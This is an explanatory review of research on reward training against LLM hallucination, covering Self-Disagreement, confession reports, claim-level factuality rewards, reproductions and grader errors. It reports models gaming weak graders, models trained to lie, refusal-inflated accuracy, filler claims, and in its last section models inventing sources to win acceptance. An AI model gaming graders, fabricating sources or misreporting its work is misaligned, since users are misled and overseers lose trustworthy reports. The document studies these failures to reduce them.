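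Abbasloo and Cheng therefore checked whether the model had learned to give wrong first answers. On the nine benchmarks from the earlier comparison with SCoRe, Qwen3-8B got 55.6% of its first answers right and Gemma 2 9B got 36.9%, compared with 54.1% and 37.0% after training for accuracy alone. This is good evidence that the models had not learned to do so, since a model that had should get fewer first answers right than one trained for accuracy alone.

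They also checked whether the model was copying the counterargument. In a version that ran the exchange but rewarded only the first answer, 69% of final answers matched the counterargument's, compared with 39–42% in versions that rewarded the verdict. Under 2% of answers were unreadable. None of these checks would detect a model that had become too stubborn, so that needs a separate test.

### Fewer surrenders, but more stubbornness

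The main test used 327 questions the models had not trained on. In the results below, Qwen3-8B answered each question, argued against its own answer and then gave a final answer. The capitulation rate is a share of all questions, including those the model first got wrong.

| Training | Capitulation | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy alone | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| SCoRe | 12.2% | 64.9% |
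| Exchange with only the first answer rewarded | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Self-Disagreement with an unpaid verdict | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 1.0% | 73.5% |

During accuracy-only training, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%. SCoRe, which does not include challenges to the first answer, also did little to help the model keep its correct answers.

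Training made the models better at keeping a correct first answer but worse at accepting a correct challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng tested them against 17 sources of counterarguments, including much stronger models. When only the first answer was right, Qwen kept it 53.3% of the time before training and 88.9% after. When only the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the correct answer 84.1% of the time before training and 53.3% after. Gemma changed in the same way, from 25.1% to 89.5% when only its first answer was right and from 93.2% to 55.4% when only the challenger was right.

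The trade raised Qwen's final accuracy on this test from 63.5% to 75.8% because wrong challenges to right answers were about three times as common as right challenges to wrong ones. Qwen gained 35.6 percentage points when the challenge was wrong and lost 30.8 when it was right, so at those rates the benefit would disappear if right challenges became about 1.2 times as common as wrong ones. This can happen with a strong challenger. Training lowered Gemma's final accuracy against GPT-5.6-sol from 76.3% to 72.3%.

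To separate better judgement from greater stubbornness, Abbasloo and Cheng also gave every version of Qwen the same first answers and counterarguments. The figures cover only cases in which exactly one side was right:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| No training, firmly told to keep its answer | 59.5% | 81.1% | 70.3% |
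| SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Self-Disagreement with an unpaid verdict | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% |
| Self-Disagreement with a larger penalty for stubbornness | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Self-Disagreement raised the average by 5.1 points. Stubbornness alone would not have raised it, because the model would have lost in one column what it gained in the other, so the model also got somewhat better at telling good challenges from bad ones. On Gemma, the average rose by 17.2 points.

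Rewarding an accurate verdict contributed less than the method's name might suggest. It made the model keep more correct answers but accept fewer correct challenges, with no clear change in the average. Most of the improvement seems to have come from requiring a verdict and rewarding the final answer. In a single run that kept the other rewards but removed the verdict entirely, final accuracy was only 59.9%.

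The content of the counterargument also mattered. When Abbasloo and Cheng replaced it with a fixed complaint that named no error, the average gain across the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7. When a larger model wrote the counterarguments, the gain was 5.1 points, so using a stronger model brought no benefit.

All of these tests had answers that a program could check, and most involved reasoning, so the gains may not carry over to factual recall.

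### Confessing after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) extends the idea to behaviour that a right-or-wrong score can't capture. In an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking, a system message prompts the model to write a report, called a confession, after it answers. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

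A separate grader scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy. The report doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the model has tricked the answer's grader, it keeps that reward and can earn more by admitting this in the report.

Suppose that a deceptive answer has earned 1 point, an honest confession earns 1, and a denial has a 20% chance of fooling the confession grader and earning 1. Confessing brings the total to 2, while denying brings it to 1.2 on average. The model has a reason to confess because it keeps the point for its answer. If the developer took that point back after a confession, confessing would leave the model with only 1 point, less than the average for denying.

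One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided that exact counts were hard to guarantee and wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though these labels were sometimes wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested confessions on prompts designed to elicit hallucinations, broken instructions, reward hacking and scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess a fifth of them. The average also combines very different kinds of failure, so it does not show how well confessions expose hallucinations.

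Another experiment used a weak model to grade both the answer and the confession. The model being trained learned to exploit the answer's grader, so its scores rose while its true performance fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth was easier than inventing a story that would pass the grader.

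Most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. This seriously limits confessions on factual questions, since a model can report afterwards that it guessed a birthday but cannot flag a wrong date that it learned as correct.

### What self-report training has shown

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, distinguishes two ways it might work. It could correct a model's tendency to lie, or it could create a special kind of output in which the model is honest even if it lies elsewhere.

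Marks considers the evidence for correcting lies fairly good, but only when training includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. In his group's experiments, training on honest self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests unlike the training data. Three of the tests used models deliberately trained to lie. Another team trained a model to lie in half of its first replies and then report honestly on them. Without the training to lie, the honesty training had almost no effect on later tests, because the model's reports had been honest from the start.

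The evidence that a model can be trained to be honest in one kind of output is weaker. Marks's group tried several ways of training a model to reserve a marked block of text for honest statements. None worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. The same lies appeared inside the block as outside it.

Marks doubts that OpenAI's confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without it, and the tests were not designed to tempt the model into false confessions. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the failures they examined, before or after training. Marks's best guess is that the model became more thorough, which would still be useful but is not the same as becoming more honest.

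Two of the researchers behind the confession work, Gabe Wu and Boaz Barak, accepted much of this but defended the results. Wu said that the grading instructions in the tests differed from those in training and were to check whether the confession mentioned a specific kind of misbehaviour, so the model was probably not just learning what the training grader scored highly. He also acknowledged that this grader tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and that on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

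Wu and Marks disagree about what would have happened in the weak-grader experiment without confession training. Wu expects that the model would have admitted its tricks much less often, while Marks expects no such drop. The researchers did not run that comparison, so the rising confession rate does not show how much the training contributed. A better test would start with a model that gives dishonest confessions and measure whether training stops them.

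Thoroughness may matter more than honesty for hallucination. Many false answers are mistakes rather than lies, and the model could find some of them by writing a more careful report.

### Whether the first answer improves

None of these rewards has clearly improved first answers more than a reward for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with correctness-only training on three models. On HotpotQA, RLCR was 0.4 to 0.9 points less accurate with all three. On other questions, it was 2.3 points more accurate with one model, 1.5 points less accurate with another and almost the same with the third.

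Damani and colleagues also trained a version in which the Brier score affected only the analysis and the stated confidence. This preserved accuracy, at 62.0%, and reduced calibration error to 0.08. But its ranking score was only 0.53, because the model had learned roughly how often it was right overall but could barely tell which answers were wrong. RLCR's ranking score was higher, at 0.69, possibly because learning to answer and learning to judge help each other, though the two versions also started from different models.

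With Self-Disagreement, nearly all of the benefit came from the review. Qwen's final accuracy against the 17 challengers rose by 12.3 points, of which 1.3 came from better first answers and 11.1 from better handling of challenges. When nobody else challenged the model, training mostly stopped the review from lowering accuracy. Over the nine benchmarks, arguing with itself reduced Qwen's accuracy from 53.3% to 50.0% before training and raised it only slightly, from 55.6% to 55.9%, afterwards.

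Confession rewards can't directly improve the answer, because they aren't applied to its tokens. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it. Letting a confession affect the answer's reward might discourage that behaviour, but it would also create an incentive to hide it.

An honest review can still improve what a user receives if the surrounding system acts on it. An application could withhold answers with low stated confidence, or send answers with a troubling confession to a person. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This gave more right answers than an ordinary majority vote, with no further training.

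## Scoring long answers claim by claim, and whether the gains hold up

Most of the rewards discussed so far treat an answer as right, wrong or withheld, which works for a question about someone's birthday. But a biography might contain twenty claims, some true and some invented. Judging the whole text at once means either overlooking the invented claims or rejecting the true ones along with them, so many methods for long answers score each claim separately.

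### From an answer to a score

The grader first uses a language model to split the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time. For example, "She studied chemistry in Leeds and moved to Oslo in 1998" becomes three claims, about what she studied, where she studied and her move. A search program then looks for passages about each claim. Finally, a language model decides whether the passages support the claim.

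FActScore (2023) scores biographies claim by claim, using Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a source could verify and checks them against web search results. It marks a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, so hallucination rates based on VeriScore include some true claims.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the usual measures for an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported:

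precision = *S*/*T*

recall at *K* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. True recall would require a list of everything worth saying, which rarely exists, so F1@*K* measures recall against *K*, a fixed number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims in several models' answers.

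Suppose a model drafts a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and *K* is 20. The table compares the draft with three shorter versions:

| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Six false claims removed | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Five safest claims only | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One safe claim only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

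A developer wants the second version, but a reward for precision alone would score the last two higher, even though they leave out most of the true claims the model could have made. F1@20 ranks the second version highest, though it also gives full credit to true claims that have nothing to do with the question.

### Paying for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent both of these shortcuts. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. The reward is

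*S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × (1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format earns −1 instead.

Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero and discourages very short answers. In the example above, the precision term is 0.50 for one safe claim, 0.83 for five, and 0.80 for the version with 14 claims. With *λ* at 0.01, the five-claim version gets a higher reward than the 14-claim version, but with *λ* at 0.1 the order reverses. A relevance bonus of 0.1 would also reverse the order if the judge preferred only the longer version.

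VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check one answer, too slow for a reward that has to score every output during training. Xilun Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing the claims in parallel.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation on its own most precise answers and then with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table averages results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a separate model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

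| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

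The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The paper's main result is a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims. It comes from the version with precision and relevance, which sets the weight on detail to 0. Imitation alone accounted for 10.9 of those points but cut the supported claims to 17.5, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 29.0.

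For comparison, the team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers. DPO had almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

### One score for the whole answer

Tong Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach with the binary retrieval-augmented reward described earlier, which pays 1 if a model grader finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise. They compared it with several other rewards on Qwen3-8B. In the table, AlpacaEval is a general test in which a model judge compares answers, adjusted for length:

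| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Model judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and barely changed scores on the general test. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly removed errors, as in the second version of the worked example.

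On PopQA's short questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

The binary reward gives no credit for including more content, though. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, a 30-claim answer earns the reward 21% of the time and a 10-claim answer 60% of the time. Only the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages shorter answers. In one experiment with the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

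Tong Chen and colleagues attribute their results to judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. Three alternative rewards lowered the quality of answers: VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5, the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict, and a factuality rating from 0 to 10. But their VeriScore comparison appears to use only the precision part of the FactGRPO reward, and rewarding precision without relevance also lowered the win rate in Xilun Chen's experiments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the binary reward would do against the full FactGRPO reward.

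### Fewer errors or fewer claims

A second all-or-nothing reward also made models say less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point only if the evidence supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for formatting errors, and they used no KL penalty.

They tested Qwen3-4B on questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding), biographies (FActScore) and general questions (LongFact). Multiplying the number of claims by the share supported gives the last column:

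| Test | Training | All claims supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Before | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| FACTS Grounding | After | 79.4% | 93.1% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| FActScore | Before | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| FActScore | After | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| LongFact | Before | 38.0% | 89.9% | 22.6 | 20.3 |
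| LongFact | After | 73.0% | 97.3% | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On FACTS Grounding and LongFact, the model's answers lost far more supported claims than unsupported ones. On LongFact, they lost six supported claims and about two unsupported ones per answer. Only the biographies, where most claims had initially been unsupported, gained supported claims.

Refusals also inflate the second FActScore result. An answer with no claims counts as fully supported, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions, so refusals could account for about 30 of the 44 points.

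Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to get fuller answers. The first rewarded answers that a model judge rated more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model. It produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

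They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims supported, and this partial credit did only marginally better. That result does not fit Tong Chen's explanation that a reward works because it withholds partial credit.

How often the models refused depended heavily on the prompt. When half the training prompts invited the model to say "I don't know" and the test prompts did not, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

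### Listing what an answer should cover

The same group returned to the problem in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this time using a checklist for each question. Two language models list the points that a good answer should cover, a third merges the lists, and a grader checks which points the answer includes. The combined reward weights having every sentence supported at 0.5, the checklist at 0.4 and a model judge's preference at 0.1.

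| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported answers | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| Adapted FactGRPO | 30.8% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 22.3% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 46.1% |

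Rewarding support alone made answers more reliable and less complete, and rewarding coverage alone did the reverse. The combined reward improved both measures on both models, though on Qwen the gain in fully supported answers was only 5.9 points. The FactGRPO row replaces the original method's precision term with the all-or-nothing check, so it is not a test of that method.

These averages include tasks in which the model is given the source text. When Qwen wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% after training with any of the rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to what the model knows about the people, which this training does not change. A reward that makes a model faithful to a document may therefore not reduce how much it invents when writing from memory.

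### When another team reran the two rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested a VeriScore reward and the binary retrieval-augmented reward on four models. The figures are F1@*K* in percent, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
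| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models much, though Tong Chen's team had reported large reductions in hallucination on both. The recall component of Luo's measure does not explain the difference. In Tong Chen's biography results, precision more than doubled and the number of correct claims held steady, which would raise F1@20 from about 0.35 to 0.51. Luo's biography score for Qwen3-8B rose by less than 0.2 points.

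The two teams used different training questions and graders. Luo and colleagues also used these rewards as baselines for their own method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully than the method they are proposing. Their method trains a model by imitation to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave unreliable material out of the answer. Models trained this way scored 2.6 to 10.3 points higher than the untrained models.

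### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues carried out the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. They began by rebuilding each one as closely as they could in its original setting.

| Method | Training | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Imitation, then DPO | Precision on factual questions, following instructions on others |
| FactAlign | Stored answers and sentences labelled good or bad | Answers with an F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences |
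| KnowRL | Imitation, then GRPO | Correct format, right answers and refusals, with some credit for true claims in the reasoning |
| FactGRPO | Imitation, then a variant of GRPO | Precision, detail and relevance |
| FAITH | Imitation, then PPO | Answers that fit an estimate of whether the model knows the fact |

None of the five reproduced in full.

In a reproduction with a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME improved factuality on biographies by 2.6 points over the standard version of the same training, compared with a published gain of 5.6. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a 51.2% win rate against the standard version. The win rate in the reproduction was only 37.7%, though it used a newer judge and substitutes for FLAME's unreleased reward models.

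FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on F1@100. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model, its score fell by 2.6 points, whereas the published result was a gain of 24.8. Their run left out a set of general training examples, and the original paper also found a slight loss without them, so much of the published gain may depend on those examples.

KnowRL shows that a model's measured accuracy can rise when it refuses more questions, even if it gets fewer right. Its published accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise in the released model, from 2.00% to 5.71%. This measure excludes refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% for its starting model. It answered two of its 35 attempted questions correctly, which gives the 5.71%, while the starting model answered nine correctly.

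Under KnowRL's reward, refusing earns more than answering whenever the chance of a right answer is below 2/3, as calculated earlier, so a model this weak on SimpleQA earns most by refusing every question. Four of the team's own training runs ended with 97–100% refusals. These runs used the released learning rate, skipped the imitation stage, or both. A run that followed the paper's settings refused only 0.2% of the time, but its average reward was −0.64, less than it would have earned by refusing every question.

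For FactGRPO, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims fell instead of rising. This run had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, so it is weak evidence against the full method.

FAITH's final stage raised precision by an average of 0.33 points across four question sets, compared with 1.20 for the nearest published version. The model was supposed to refuse questions when it lacked the knowledge to answer them, but it almost never did, even though the system classified 17–56% of the questions as unknown to the model.

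### The five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and tested every version on the same questions with the same graders. A model grader, GPT-4o, marked 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The shares of wrong answers are what remains after right answers and abstentions:

| Method | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
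|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model. FLAME abstained a little more on SimpleQA, which removed 37 errors and two right answers per 1,000 questions. That would be a small improvement under a scoring rule that penalizes errors, such as *TruthRL*'s.

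Training with FactGRPO or FAITH made models much worse at short questions. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model, and FAITH got nearly every question wrong. The FactGRPO model had almost the same results after its imitation stage alone, so reinforcement learning was not the cause.

For long answers, the team used VeriScore on 490 biography prompts. They also had a language model remove claims that were irrelevant to the prompt and then recalculated the scores:

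| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

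FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are extremely short. Its average biography fell from 274 words before training to 3 afterwards. Its imitation stage uses short reference answers from quiz-style questions, and the model learned to answer everything in that form. Its gain in precision on relevant claims is statistically significant, but a developer who used only that column to choose a model would pick one that cannot write a biography.

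The other significant gain is FactGRPO's rise from 0.325 to 0.342 in the last column. This gain was no longer significant when the team set *K* to 23, the median after adding this model's answers.

On Alpaca-Fact, a second set of 248 general questions, no method did significantly better than the untrained model. FactGRPO had the highest precision, 0.624 against 0.618, but with irrelevant claims removed it scored 0.471 against 0.491.

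### True claims that do not answer the question

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are supported but irrelevant. When one FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93 out of 1.

That model came from a first run that mistakenly left out the relevance term. The team added it and trained again, but the total reward still rose with the number of filler claims. The relevance term adds at most 0.1 and contributed about 0.03 on average, too little to offset the credit for true but irrelevant claims.

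However, the figures do not show that FactGRPO training created the filler. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some, which is at the low end of the range for models that wrote full answers. The untrained model already wrote filler too, since removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision from 0.351 to 0.283. The reward favors filler, but this short run did not clearly make the model write more of it.

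The team also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of FLAME's own model. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model highest only because the other models did not use the format it required. Such rewards seem unlikely to have produced large gains in this test.

### How much the scores depend on the grader

Several grading choices changed the results more than any training method did. Choosing *K* to suit a different set of models changed F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote full answers. It also changed how those models ranked, and FactGRPO then scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

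For short answers, Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight judge gpt-oss-120b, which changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6% for the untrained model, to 29.4% for FactGRPO and to 18.6% for FAITH, so FactGRPO and FAITH scored far below the untrained model under both judges.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

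VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. If those rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, about 17 of its 27.6 claims would be supported instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose a balanced sample and both had to agree on the label.

The relevance check was also too strict. Where the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims it had kept and 55% of those it had removed, so the figures overstate the amount of filler.

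### What the reproduction leaves open

The limits of Amatya and colleagues' experiments weaken their finding of no gain. They used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, instead of the whole network. They trained each method once, so it is unclear how much chance affected the results. They also used less training than the original studies. FactGRPO ran for a tenth of its original steps, and FAITH's reinforcement learning used about 11% of its training questions.

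The reward could do little to change the models under these conditions. On long answers, the stage after imitation changed precision and F1@*K* by less than three points for every method, so the comparison tests the imitation stages better than it tests the rewards. However, Luo and colleagues found a gain of more than six points on Llama-3.1-8B with a VeriScore reward, which suggests that a different training set-up can produce a larger effect on this model.

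FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the shared test because the team, to save work, reused answers written by the much larger Llama 2 70B. The method is meant to train a model on its own factual answers, so that the model does not learn to state things it does not know.

Amatya and colleagues did not test the binary retrieval-augmented reward, either of Wang's rewards, Luo's method, *TruthRL*, SCoRe, RLCR, Self-Disagreement or confession training, so their results do not show whether any of these would reproduce.

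## What goes wrong when the grader is a language model

When Amatya and colleagues replaced one model grader with another, up to a third of their TruthfulQA labels changed. When a grader sets the reward, its errors also change the model being trained.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors, mostly in mathematics and code. Rules that compare answers tend to reject correct ones, while model graders tend to accept wrong ones. The second error is worse for hallucination because it rewards the model for false statements.

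### Matching a reference and judging the truth

A grader with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how well models do this. Five of the researchers marked 500 answers by majority vote, and they could use search engines but not language models. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

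Without a reference answer, the grader has to work out or remember the answer itself. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without a reference answer. The graders recognized right answers more reliably on easy questions, and caught fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer.

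Gupta and Joshi report that, for one grader in this study, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. The same grader rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. A grader may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves during training, although researchers have measured this mainly on fixed sets of answers. The knowledge questions were also multiple choice, so a grader could sometimes work out the answer by reasoning, which it can't do for a fact such as a person's birthday.

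### How grading errors move the abstention threshold

Suppose a developer uses *TruthRL*'s three values, with +1 for an answer the grader accepts, −1 for one it rejects and 0 for an abstention. If the grader never errs, answering pays above 50% confidence. Now suppose it rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A right answer earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a probability *p* of being right, the model earns on average

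0.9*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.6

The average reward for answering is above zero when *p* is above 0.4, so the grader's errors lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 40%. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0 on average, the same as an abstention. Answering then earns 0.9*p* on average, which is positive for any *p* above zero, so the model should always answer.

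More generally, let *t* be the threshold the developer wants, *a* the share of right answers the grader accepts and *e* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The threshold the model actually faces is

(*t* − *e*) / (*a* − *e*)

The earlier calculation for *TruthRL*'s rule-based grader, where *a* × *p* had to exceed the threshold, is the case in which *e* is 0. The last two rows of the table use error rates on MATH problems from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them:

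| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Intended threshold 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Worked example | 5% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Worked example, more lenient | 5% | 50% | Always answer | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.84 | Never answer |
| Model grader | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.33 | 0.82 | Never answer |

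The same model grader can make a policy answer too readily when the penalty is small and stop answering when it is large, because accepting wrong answers matters most at low thresholds and rejecting right ones matters most at high thresholds. At an intended threshold of 0.9, if the grader accepts fewer than 90% of right answers, abstaining is the best choice even for a model that is certain and correct.

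A developer who knew both error rates could adjust the penalty to compensate. In the first worked example, raising the penalty for a rejected answer from 1 to 1.35 brings the threshold back to about 50%. But this works only while the error rates stay the same, and training tends to change them.

### Why training finds the grader's weak spots

If a grader's errors did not depend on an answer's content, every wrong answer would have the same 20% chance of being accepted. The threshold would still move, but training would not favor one wrong answer over another. The average gap in reward between right and wrong answers would shrink to 75% of what it would be with an error-free grader, which would mainly slow learning.

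Real graders find some falsehoods more convincing than others. Suppose a grader with no reference answer accepts 10% of bare wrong dates but 60% of wrong dates that come with an invented source:

| Output | Accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True date | 95% | +0.9 |
| Wrong date with an invented source | 60% | +0.2 |
| "I don't know" | Not applicable | 0 |
| Bare wrong date | 10% | −0.8 |

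If one wrong answer in five cites a source at the start of training, the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, as in the first worked example. But a model that does not know the date gets more reward by inventing a source than by abstaining. As training makes invented sources more common, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts rises from 20% towards 60%, even though the grader has not changed.

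Experiments with deliberately faulty graders show the same difference. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Lv and colleagues in which the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under a correct grader. But Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when the grader reversed its verdicts on 30%.

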